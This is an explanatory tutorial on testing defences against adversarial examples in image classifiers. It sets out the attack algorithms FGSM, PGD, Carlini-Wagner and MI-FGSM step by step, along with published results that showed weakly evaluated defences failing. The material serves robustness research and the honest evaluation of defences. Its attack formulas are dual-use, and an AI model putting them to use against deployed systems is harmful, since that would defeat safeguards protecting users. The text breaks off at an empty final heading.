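# Testing Defences Against Adversarial Examples with Iterative and Transfer Attacks

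## What does it mean to test a defence against adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard example is a photograph altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the copy. Such attacks are older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues trace them to work in the mid-2000s on evading spam filters by making small changes to a message. Interest grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks for images, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

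A defence is any change to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to prevent errors on adversarial examples. Testing a defence means searching for inputs that still break it, so the result depends on how good the search was. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most papers proposing a defence are shown soon after publication to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests.

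### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x, here scaled from 0 to 1, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier outputs the most probable class. A loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ classifies an image x with true label y. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

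Training uses the gradient of the loss J with respect to the model's parameters θ to change θ and make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves θ unchanged and takes the gradient with respect to the image instead, written ∇ₓJ. For each pixel value, this gradient contains the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Slightly increasing the pixel values where the rate is positive and decreasing them where it is negative makes the model's answer worse.

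*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes to an image can fool a model. It uses a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each value stays at ε however large the image is, but the change in the score grows with n. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, with every weight 0.1 in size and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 9.6. If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by less than 0.2. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Testing a defence with random noise is therefore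 a poor substitute for testing it with an attack.

### Budgets and targets

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. In the L∞ norm, ε is the most that any one pixel value may change. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by as many as eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each value. Moving all 3,072 values of the small image by 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 1.74, but an L2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn a single value from 0 to 1, which the L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids.

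An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label chosen by the attacker, which is harder. Szegedy and colleagues framed the targeted attack as a search for the smallest L2 change that yields the chosen label while keeping all pixel values in range. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so they approximated it. Most tests of defences now fix the perturbation budget first and check whether any image within it makes the attack succeed.

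These budgets are a convention. The idea is that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so a changed answer must be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers face no such neat limit, but defend the convention because it is precise enough to measure and because a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

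### Robust accuracy is a worst case

An image counts as safe only if the classifier gives the right answer for every allowed version of it, including the unaltered one. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that are safe. In symbols, with C(x′) for the classifier's answer, it is the share of pairs (x, y) for which

C(x′) = y for all valid images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The words "for all" make the claim hard to test. Sampling a few thousand test images gives a good estimate of ordinary accuracy, which is an average, but sampling does not work for a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because the small image above has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions at a budget of 8/255.

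Evaluators test a defence by running an attack, which can prove that the model fails on an image but not that it is safe. Suppose that after an attack on 100 test images the model is wrong on 30, including any it got wrong before the attack. Anyone can confirm those 30 failures by checking the altered images. For the other 70, the test shows only that this attack found no altered image that fools the model. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 70%, and it may be zero. If a second attack breaks 15 of the 70, the upper limit drops to 55%, and no further attack can raise it.

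The same experiment yields a different figure if the evaluator reports attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. If the model had already misclassified 5 of the 100 images before the attack, the attack caused errors on 25 of the other 95. The success rate is 30% (30 of 100) if the 5 are counted and 26% (25 of 95) if they are excluded. Papers differ on whether they count these images, so readers need to check which method a paper uses.

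In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define the true adversarial risk L as the average, over test images, of the highest loss anywhere within the budget. The measured risk L̂ is the average loss on the images that one attack finds. They call the difference, L − L̂, the model's obscurity to that attack. This difference is never negative, so a weak attack never overestimates the risk, whereas ordinary test error can be too high or too low. The test also doesn't reveal how large the difference is. For PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 75% in the original style of test and below 10% under Uesato and colleagues' attack.

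For small networks, evaluators can compute the true worst-case error rate and see how far an attack falls short of it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote a network as a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables and gave these to an exact solver. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example for each image or proves that none exists. They compared the results with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, on classifiers of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the images for one network, and the exact figure was 4.38%. At ε = 0.4, for a network of the same design, PGD found errors on 39.22% and the exact figure was 48.98%, so an evaluator relying on PGD would have reported a robust accuracy of about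 61% instead of 51%.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound comes from proving that images are safe. When the solver runs out of time on some images, a gap remains between the two bounds. For one of their networks, Tjeng and colleagues could establish only that robust accuracy was between 69% and 86%. A weak attack can account for part of such a gap. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), correcting several faults in PGD brought accuracy under attack to within 0.46 percentage points of the proven bound in the best case. Exact solving takes too much computation for most networks of practical size, so only an upper bound is available for them.

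### What the attacker knows

A robust accuracy figure also depends on how much the attacker knows. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, distinguish black-box attackers who can query the model from those who can't. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, add grey-box attackers, who fall between black-box and white-box. The table uses the example of a classifier with a denoiser in front of it.

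| Attack | What the attacker has | How the attack proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The bare classifier; no idea that a denoiser is present | Computes examples on the bare classifier and submits them |
| Black-box by transfer | No access to the target's parameters | Computes examples on a surrogate model and hopes that they fool the target too |
| Black-box by query | The target's outputs, either scores or only the final label | Tries many inputs and learns from the answers |
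| Grey-box | Part of the system, such as the design without the parameters | Varies with what is missing |
| White-box | The whole system, denoiser and parameters included | Attacks classifier and denoiser together |

In an oblivious attack, the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. The attack is easy to mistake for a strong one, and a paper may describe it as white-box, because it often uses PGD with full access to the classifier's gradients.

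A description of what the attacker could compute is more informative than a label such as "grey-box", because papers use these labels differently. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial knowledge in general. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a grey-box attacker knows about the defence and can run it but cannot compute gradients through it, while an attacker unaware of the defence is "black-box" even with access to the classifier's gradients. In *PurSAMERE* (2026), a grey-box attacker has access to the classifier but not the cleaning step, and in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a grey-box attacker does not know the defence.

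A defence that works against an attacker unaware of it can fail against one who knows about it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied several detectors, including a digit classifier with an extra output class for adversarial inputs. It caught 98.5% of the examples they had computed on the undefended model. When they attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change they needed grew only from 2.05 to 2.26 in L2 length. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports the same pattern in more recent tests on full-resolution web-shop pages given to AI agents. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an unaware attacker and 8.3% against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. With added random noise instead, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%. The samples were small,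 60 in the unaware case, but the drops are far too large for sample size to explain.

A defence should be tested on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret if the secret is easy to replace when it leaks and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but the existence of a denoiser does not. They call resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". The 2017 detection study used such an attacker, but its two authors now discourage others from citing it as a reason to do the same.

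One fair objection to white-box testing is that real attackers seldom have a model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that it had marked uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, and showed no sign of using gradients. If a defence is built only for such conditions, its designers can reasonably say so and test it with black-box attacks. But success against a black-box attacker implies nothing about a better-informed one, whereas a model that withstands every white-box attack within a given budget also withstands every black-box attack within it.

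### The families of defence

**Adversarial training** adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on single-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and can make the model overfit to the attack used in training.

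**Denoising and purification** clean the input before classification. Early versions used JPEG compression or simple filters. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes later versions that use generative models, including diffusion models, to move an image back towards the clean data. One denoiser did very well against oblivious attacks, which ignore the defence, but failed against attacks that took it into account.

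**Randomisation** changes the input or the model at random on each run, so the attacker cannot know exactly which version will be used.

**Detection** leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects inputs that look tampered with. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a later proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

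**Certified methods** prove that no change within the budget alters the answer for a given image. Some check the network with a solver or with bounds that are faster to compute. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which allows a guarantee in the L2 norm. Networks with these guarantees can be less accurate on unaltered images. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), a network that sorted small photographs into 1,000 classes had proofs for about 6% of the test images at a budget of 1/255. It misclassified 84% of the test images without any attack, compared with 49% for a network with ordinary training.

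## How do iterative attacks search for the worst input?

No formula gives the worst image within a budget ε for a deep network, so most white-box attacks try to increase the loss J by following its gradient ∇ₓJ, usually in many steps.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient ∇ₓJ at the original image x, and let δ be the change that the attacker adds. For small changes the loss is nearly linear in δ:

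J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ range from −ε to ε whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. Doing this for every pixel value gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Under an L∞ budget, each pixel value has its own limit and the attacker gains nothing by staying below it, so a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. An L2 budget is shared between the pixel values, so the best step is ε·g/‖g‖₂, which changes the values with the largest gradients most. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

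FGSM needs only one gradient per image. For logistic regression with two classes, it finds the exact worst input within the allowed perturbation, because the loss depends on a single weighted sum of the pixel values and always rises as that sum moves away from the correct class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

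In a deep network, the linear approximation can become inaccurate well inside the budget. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their output is a linear function of the image within each of many small regions and changes slope at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a straight line in the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a line in a random direction, and presents this as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That conclusion may be too strong, since a path can cross many borders where the slope barely changes. But the crossings are still a reason to distrust a gradient computed only at the starting point.

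Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, saw the effect on Inception v3, which classifies photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. FGSM with a budget of 2/255 roughly halved the model's accuracy, but accuracy then stayed about level until the budget reached 32/255. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does and vastly more, so the plateau reflects the limits of the attack and is weak evidence about the model.

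### Small steps with clipping

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Papers call the result either the basic iterative method (BIM) or iterative FGSM (I-FGSM). It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) },

where α is the step size. The Clip operation brings any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the nearest allowed value, and also keeps it between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one brightness level per step. Their rule for the number of steps gives 10 at a budget of 8/255 and 20 at 16/255, enough to reach the edge of the budget with a few steps to spare. On Inception v3 this did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48/255.

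An example with two "pixels" shows why recomputing the gradient helps. Suppose the changes are d1 and d2, each limited to ±1, and the loss is

J = d1 + 2·d2 − 4·d2².

The gradient is (1, 2 − 8·d2). At the start, (0, 0), it is (1, 2), and both signs are positive. One full FGSM step therefore lands at (1, 1), where J = 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. The loss at the start was 0, so the attack has made the model's answer better. Four steps of 0.25, taking sign(0) as 0, go as follows:

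| Step | d1 | d2 | Gradient at this point | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | 1.25 |

After the first step the gradient for d2 is zero, so d2 stays constant while d1 continues to the edge. The final value, 1.25, is the highest in the square. A fifth step would take d1 to 1.25, and clipping would return it to 1.

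The step size of 0.25 happens to fit this loss exactly. With steps of 0.2, d2 overshoots the peak and then keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.4. Once d1 has reached 1, the loss alternates between 1.24 and 1.16, so the attacker does slightly better by keeping the best point visited than the last one. Four steps of 0.1 reach only (0.4, 0.2), where J = 0.64, because the attack stops with most of its budget for d1 unused.

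Iteration matters most when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels and let each method use as large a perturbation as it needed. FGSM produced the target label for 2% of the images and the iterative version for 99%.

### Random starts: projected gradient descent

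An iterative attack that always starts from the original image can climb to a nearby local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss, and miss a higher one elsewhere. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started from a random point within the budget. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly from −ε to ε,

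xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this is the clipping that BIM already does. For an L2 budget, it means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε. The method is called "descent" because optimisation problems are conventionally written as minimisation, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

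The evaluator can run PGD from several random starts and count an image as a failure if any run fools the model. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses "PGD" for a version that starts from the unaltered image, so evaluators should state how they chose their starting points.

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to study the loss surface. For each of several test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated higher maxima. The conjecture was also based on the models they examined, and later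 defences produced much less regular loss surfaces.

### When the gradient vanishes

PGD usually maximises the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, known as the cross-entropy loss. This choice has a weakness. Write Zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its probability after the softmax. The gradient is then

∇ₓJ = Σᵢ≠y pᵢ · ∇ₓ(Zᵢ − Z_y).

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's logit, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. If the model is very confident in the right answer, all of these weights are close to zero. When the true class's logit is 20 higher than a wrong class's, the wrong class's weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. When the gap is more than about 104, the weight is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, and the computer rounds it to zero.

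A small gradient does not weaken an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, as long as those signs are correct. A gradient of exactly zero stops the attack, and rounding errors can corrupt the signs before the gradient reaches zero. This can happen even if the model is no more robust. For example, multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the model's predicted classes unchanged but can reduce the gradient to zero.

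A defence called defensive distillation had much this effect. Its designers trained one network with the logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, which spreads the probabilities more evenly across the classes. They then trained a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T, and used that network without the division. According to Carlini and Wagner, this makes the logits about T times larger. In a network distilled at T = 100, the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. In initial tests, the defence reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

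Dividing the logits by T again before computing the loss restored the gradient for one of the older attacks. FGSM still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's own attack avoids the softmax by working directly with the logits. Like Szegedy and colleagues' attack, it looks for the smallest change that produces a target label t. The L2 version minimises

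‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠t Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The function f is a margin loss that measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class. With κ = 0, f is positive until the target class's score matches that highest score and zero from then on, so the attack can then focus on making the change smaller. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target class's score is higher by κ. The model misclassifies the resulting example with more confidence, and the example is more likely to fool other models too.

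The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack keeps the change too small to reach the target label, and if c is too large, the attack makes a bigger change than it needs. Carlini and Wagner found c by binary search. They ran the whole optimisation, lowered c if the attack succeeded, raised c if it failed, and kept the smallest change that worked. Their comparisons used 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

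The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this without clipping by writing each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising over w. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid pixel value. Real images have only 256 brightness levels, so at the end they rounded the values and, where rounding spoiled the example, adjusted individual pixels until it worked again.

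They chose the margin loss after testing seven candidates on a digit classifier with random targets. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, but its changes were about 25% larger on average than those from the margin loss. A margin computed from the probabilities instead of the logits succeeded only 44% of the time. Their attack succeeded on every image against defensively distilled networks. It needed an average L2 change of 2.2 for digits, compared with 1.76 on an undistilled network. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the averages were 0.60 with distillation and 0.33 without. Distillation made the smallest changes somewhat larger, but they remained hard to see.

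This kind of attack gives a distance for each image, so one run can give an upper bound on robust accuracy at many budgets. PGD can also use the margin loss. For an untargeted attack, it can maximise maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ − Z_y, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

### What each setting changes

The loss determines the direction the attack takes, and a poor choice can make a defence look far more accurate under attack than it is. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with several losses on published defences. For one CIFAR-10 defence, at a budget of 8/255, cross-entropy left an accuracy of 79.12% and the margin loss 40.07%. Cross-entropy gave 40.15% once they divided the logits by the gap between the two largest, which suggests that numerical error caused the difference. The margin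 loss gave the lower accuracy on 12 of their 15 CIFAR-10 models at this budget, but by less than three points on 11 of those. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on the remaining three and on all five of their digit classifiers, so running both losses is safer than choosing one.

The loss is only a proxy for the number of errors, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), two adversarially trained models had average losses only 0.052 apart after 20 steps of PGD, although their robust accuracies differed.

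More steps let the attack follow a curved loss surface. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 87.3% of unaltered images. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on 12 defended models and found that most of the images it could get misclassified needed only two or three steps. But some images can need thousands, and the evaluator cannot tell in advance which.

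When PGD could not break an image, it often fell into a cycle at the edge of the budget, like the alternation between 0.2 and 0.4 in the example above. A fixed-step attack that returns to an earlier point repeats the same moves forever, so Doldo and colleagues stopped the attack there without changing the result. This cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models. But on two models for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, most of the unbroken images had not entered a cycle after 1,000 steps.

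Step size and step count must be chosen together. Starting from the original image, n steps of size α cannot reach the edge of the budget unless nα is at least ε, and the attack needs extra steps to correct its course. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes tests on tabular security data in which PGD looked weaker than FGSM, which should not happen when the attack is well tuned. The step size of 0.01 was too small, and PGD overtook FGSM once it was raised to 0.05. Steps that are too large jump over narrow peaks. Doldo and colleagues used a step size of ε/4, which worked fairly well but was not the best value for every model. Some newer attacks, including those in the AutoAttack suite, adjust the step size automatically.

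The value of restarts depends heavily on the model. In Doldo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, starting again from a random point whenever PGD entered a cycle changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier fell from 93.2% to 90.4% when they increased the number of starts from one to 20, with 40 steps each. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a far larger effect in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They trained a digit classifier with clean logit pairing, a defence that encourages similar logits for random pairs of training images. The classifier's accuracy was 29.1% after one run of 200 steps and 4.1% after 10,000 such runs. For some images, only a few of the starting points led to an adversarial example, and finding them took up to two million gradient computations per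 image.

### How a short run overstated robustness

Adversarial logit pairing is a related defence that looked strong in a short test. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial version. On ImageNet, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty.

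They tried several attacks and reported the worst result, but none took more than 10 steps or changed a pixel value by more than 2/255 per step. Reaching the edge of the budget from the original image takes eight such steps, which leaves two for correction. From a random start near the opposite edge, 10 steps may not be enough to get there. The attacks were also all targeted, on the grounds that confusing two similar dog breeds is not a meaningful failure on ImageNet. Targeted attacks are easier to resist than untargeted ones, so this also weakened the claim.

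Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the targeted attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen target label for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

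An ordinary network also had roughly zero accuracy at this budget, but the attack needed fewer steps to break it. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images, the defended model's surface was sometimes lower and bumpier near the original image. The defence had slowed the search without removing the adversarial examples. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% result therefore does not directly disprove the 27.9% figure, but it shows that 10 or 20 steps were too few to test this kind of model.

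Mosbach and colleagues tested a different released model, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They also trained digit classifiers with logit squeezing, another method Kannan and colleagues proposed, which penalises large logits. The table compares both with ordinary adversarial training. The budget is 0.3 for digits and 16/255 for Tiny ImageNet. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted.

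| Model | Accuracy, short run | Accuracy, more and larger steps | Accuracy, same with many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

For digits, Mosbach and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 in the table's first column, 200 steps of about 0.2 in the second, and 10,000 starts in the last. For Tiny ImageNet, they used 10 steps of 2/255, 400 steps of 4/255, and 100 starts. They changed both step size and step count between the first two columns, so the table cannot separate their effects, but the last column shows the effect of restarts alone.

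On Tiny ImageNet, logit pairing led adversarial training by about six points under the short run but trailed it by almost 13 points under the strongest attack. Part of its early lead may have come from higher accuracy on unaltered images, which was 72.0% for the logit pairing model and 41.2% for the adversarially trained one.

Some versions of logit pairing resisted attacks better. When Mosbach and colleagues combined it with training entirely on adversarial examples, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under the strongest attack was 16.5%, compared with 16.3% without the pairing. On digits, with half of the training images adversarial, accuracy was 89.9% with pairing and 88.2% without. The researchers could not tell whether such gains reflected real robustness or a loss surface that was still too rough for their attack.

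## Why can more iterations weaken transfer, and what does momentum change?

Adding steps to a white-box attack uses more computing time but cannot weaken the attack if the evaluator keeps the best point visited. This safeguard doesn't work for a transfer attack, because the attacker sees only the surrogate's loss and cannot tell when a step that raises it lowers the target's loss.

In early tests, iteration often made transfer worse. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed untargeted examples on Inception v3 and tried them on a related network, Inception v4. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 every time but fooled Inception v4 on only 22.8% of the images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. Their own attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), fooled Inception v4 on 48.8%. MI-FGSM remains a common base for newer transfer attacks,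 including the one in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026).

### The MI-FGSM algorithm

I-FGSM chooses each step from the gradient at the current image alone. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of that total. Given an image x with label y, a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ, it works as follows:

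1. Set the step size α = ε/T, the running total g₀ = 0 and the starting image x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y) on the surrogate.
3. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and add the result to the decayed total: gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the total's sign: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).
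5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete, and return the last image.

T steps of size ε/T cannot exceed the budget, so the attack needs clipping only to keep pixel values valid. Dong and colleagues normalised the gradient because its size varies widely between steps, and one large gradient could otherwise dominate the total. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM. With μ = 1 the total is a plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far, and with μ between 0 and 1 older gradients count for progressively less.

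The table shows four steps of each attack on a two-pixel image, with μ = 1 and α = ε/4. It uses the same gradients for both attacks to show the effect of the running total. In a real attack, the two methods would reach different images after the second step and compute different gradients there.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves by | Running total | MI-FGSM moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
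| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+α, +α) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+α, +α) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (+α, −α) | (1.4, 0.2) | (+α, +α) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.3) | (+α, +α) | (2.1, 0.5) | (+α, +α) |
| 4 | (0.9, −0.1) | (+α, −α) | (3.0, 0.4) | (+α, +α) |

Both attacks move the first pixel by the full ε. On the second pixel, I-FGSM steps up, down, up and down, ending where it began, while MI-FGSM steps up every time and reaches ε. The upward gradients on this pixel, 0.4 and 0.3, are larger than the downward ones, 0.2 and 0.1. I-FGSM ignores this difference in size because it takes the sign of each gradient separately, whereas MI-FGSM takes the sign of the sum of the gradients so far.

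### What the 2017 experiments found

Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images that all the models classified correctly, so the attack caused every error counted as a success. The budget was 16/255, the iterative attacks took 10 steps, and μ was 1. The table gives the success rates for examples computed on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
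|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

They repeated the test with each of the other three networks as the surrogate, which gives 12 pairs of surrogate and target. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate on all 12, between 1.8 and 3 times that of I-FGSM. I-FGSM did worse than FGSM on 10 pairs. The other two both had Inception v3 as the target, so iteration did not always weaken transfer. Against three further networks that had adversarial examples in their training data, MI-FGSM with a single surrogate still failed on most images, succeeding on at most 26.1%.

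Dong and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. When they raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, success on the other networks rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then fell. It may have fallen because the first gradient largely fixes the direction when μ is large, which makes the attack behave much like FGSM. At μ = 2, the first of 10 gradients has a weight of 512 in the final total, and the nine later ones have a combined weight of 511.

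With one step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both the same as FGSM. As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on the other networks gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. In another test, as the perturbation budget rose from 1/255 to 40/255, MI-FGSM's success on ResNet-152 grew faster than FGSM's or I-FGSM's. An attacker using momentum could therefore reach a given success rate with a less visible change.

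### Overfitting to the surrogate

Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, and success on other models to performance on new data. In this comparison, FGSM underfits because it relies on one gradient that may be inaccurate far from the original image, while I-FGSM overfits because it fits details of the surrogate's loss surface that other models do not share.

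Attacks that are better at fooling the surrogate sometimes transfer worse. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested AutoAttack, a suite of strong white-box attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. AutoAttack and I-FGSM both fooled ResNet-50 on more than 99% of the images, but AutoAttack transferred to Inception v3 on 13.9% and I-FGSM on 18.5%. AutoAttack also transferred less well than I-FGSM to the other five targets. It was designed to find errors in the model under attack, whether or not other models share them.

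Dong and colleagues also found that when an attack used several surrogates at once, iteration without momentum transferred better than FGSM. This fits the idea that more iterations weaken transfer because the attack relies on one model. But "overfitting" mainly describes the pattern of success on the surrogate and failure elsewhere. It doesn't explain what in the search produces that pattern.

### Escape from poor maxima

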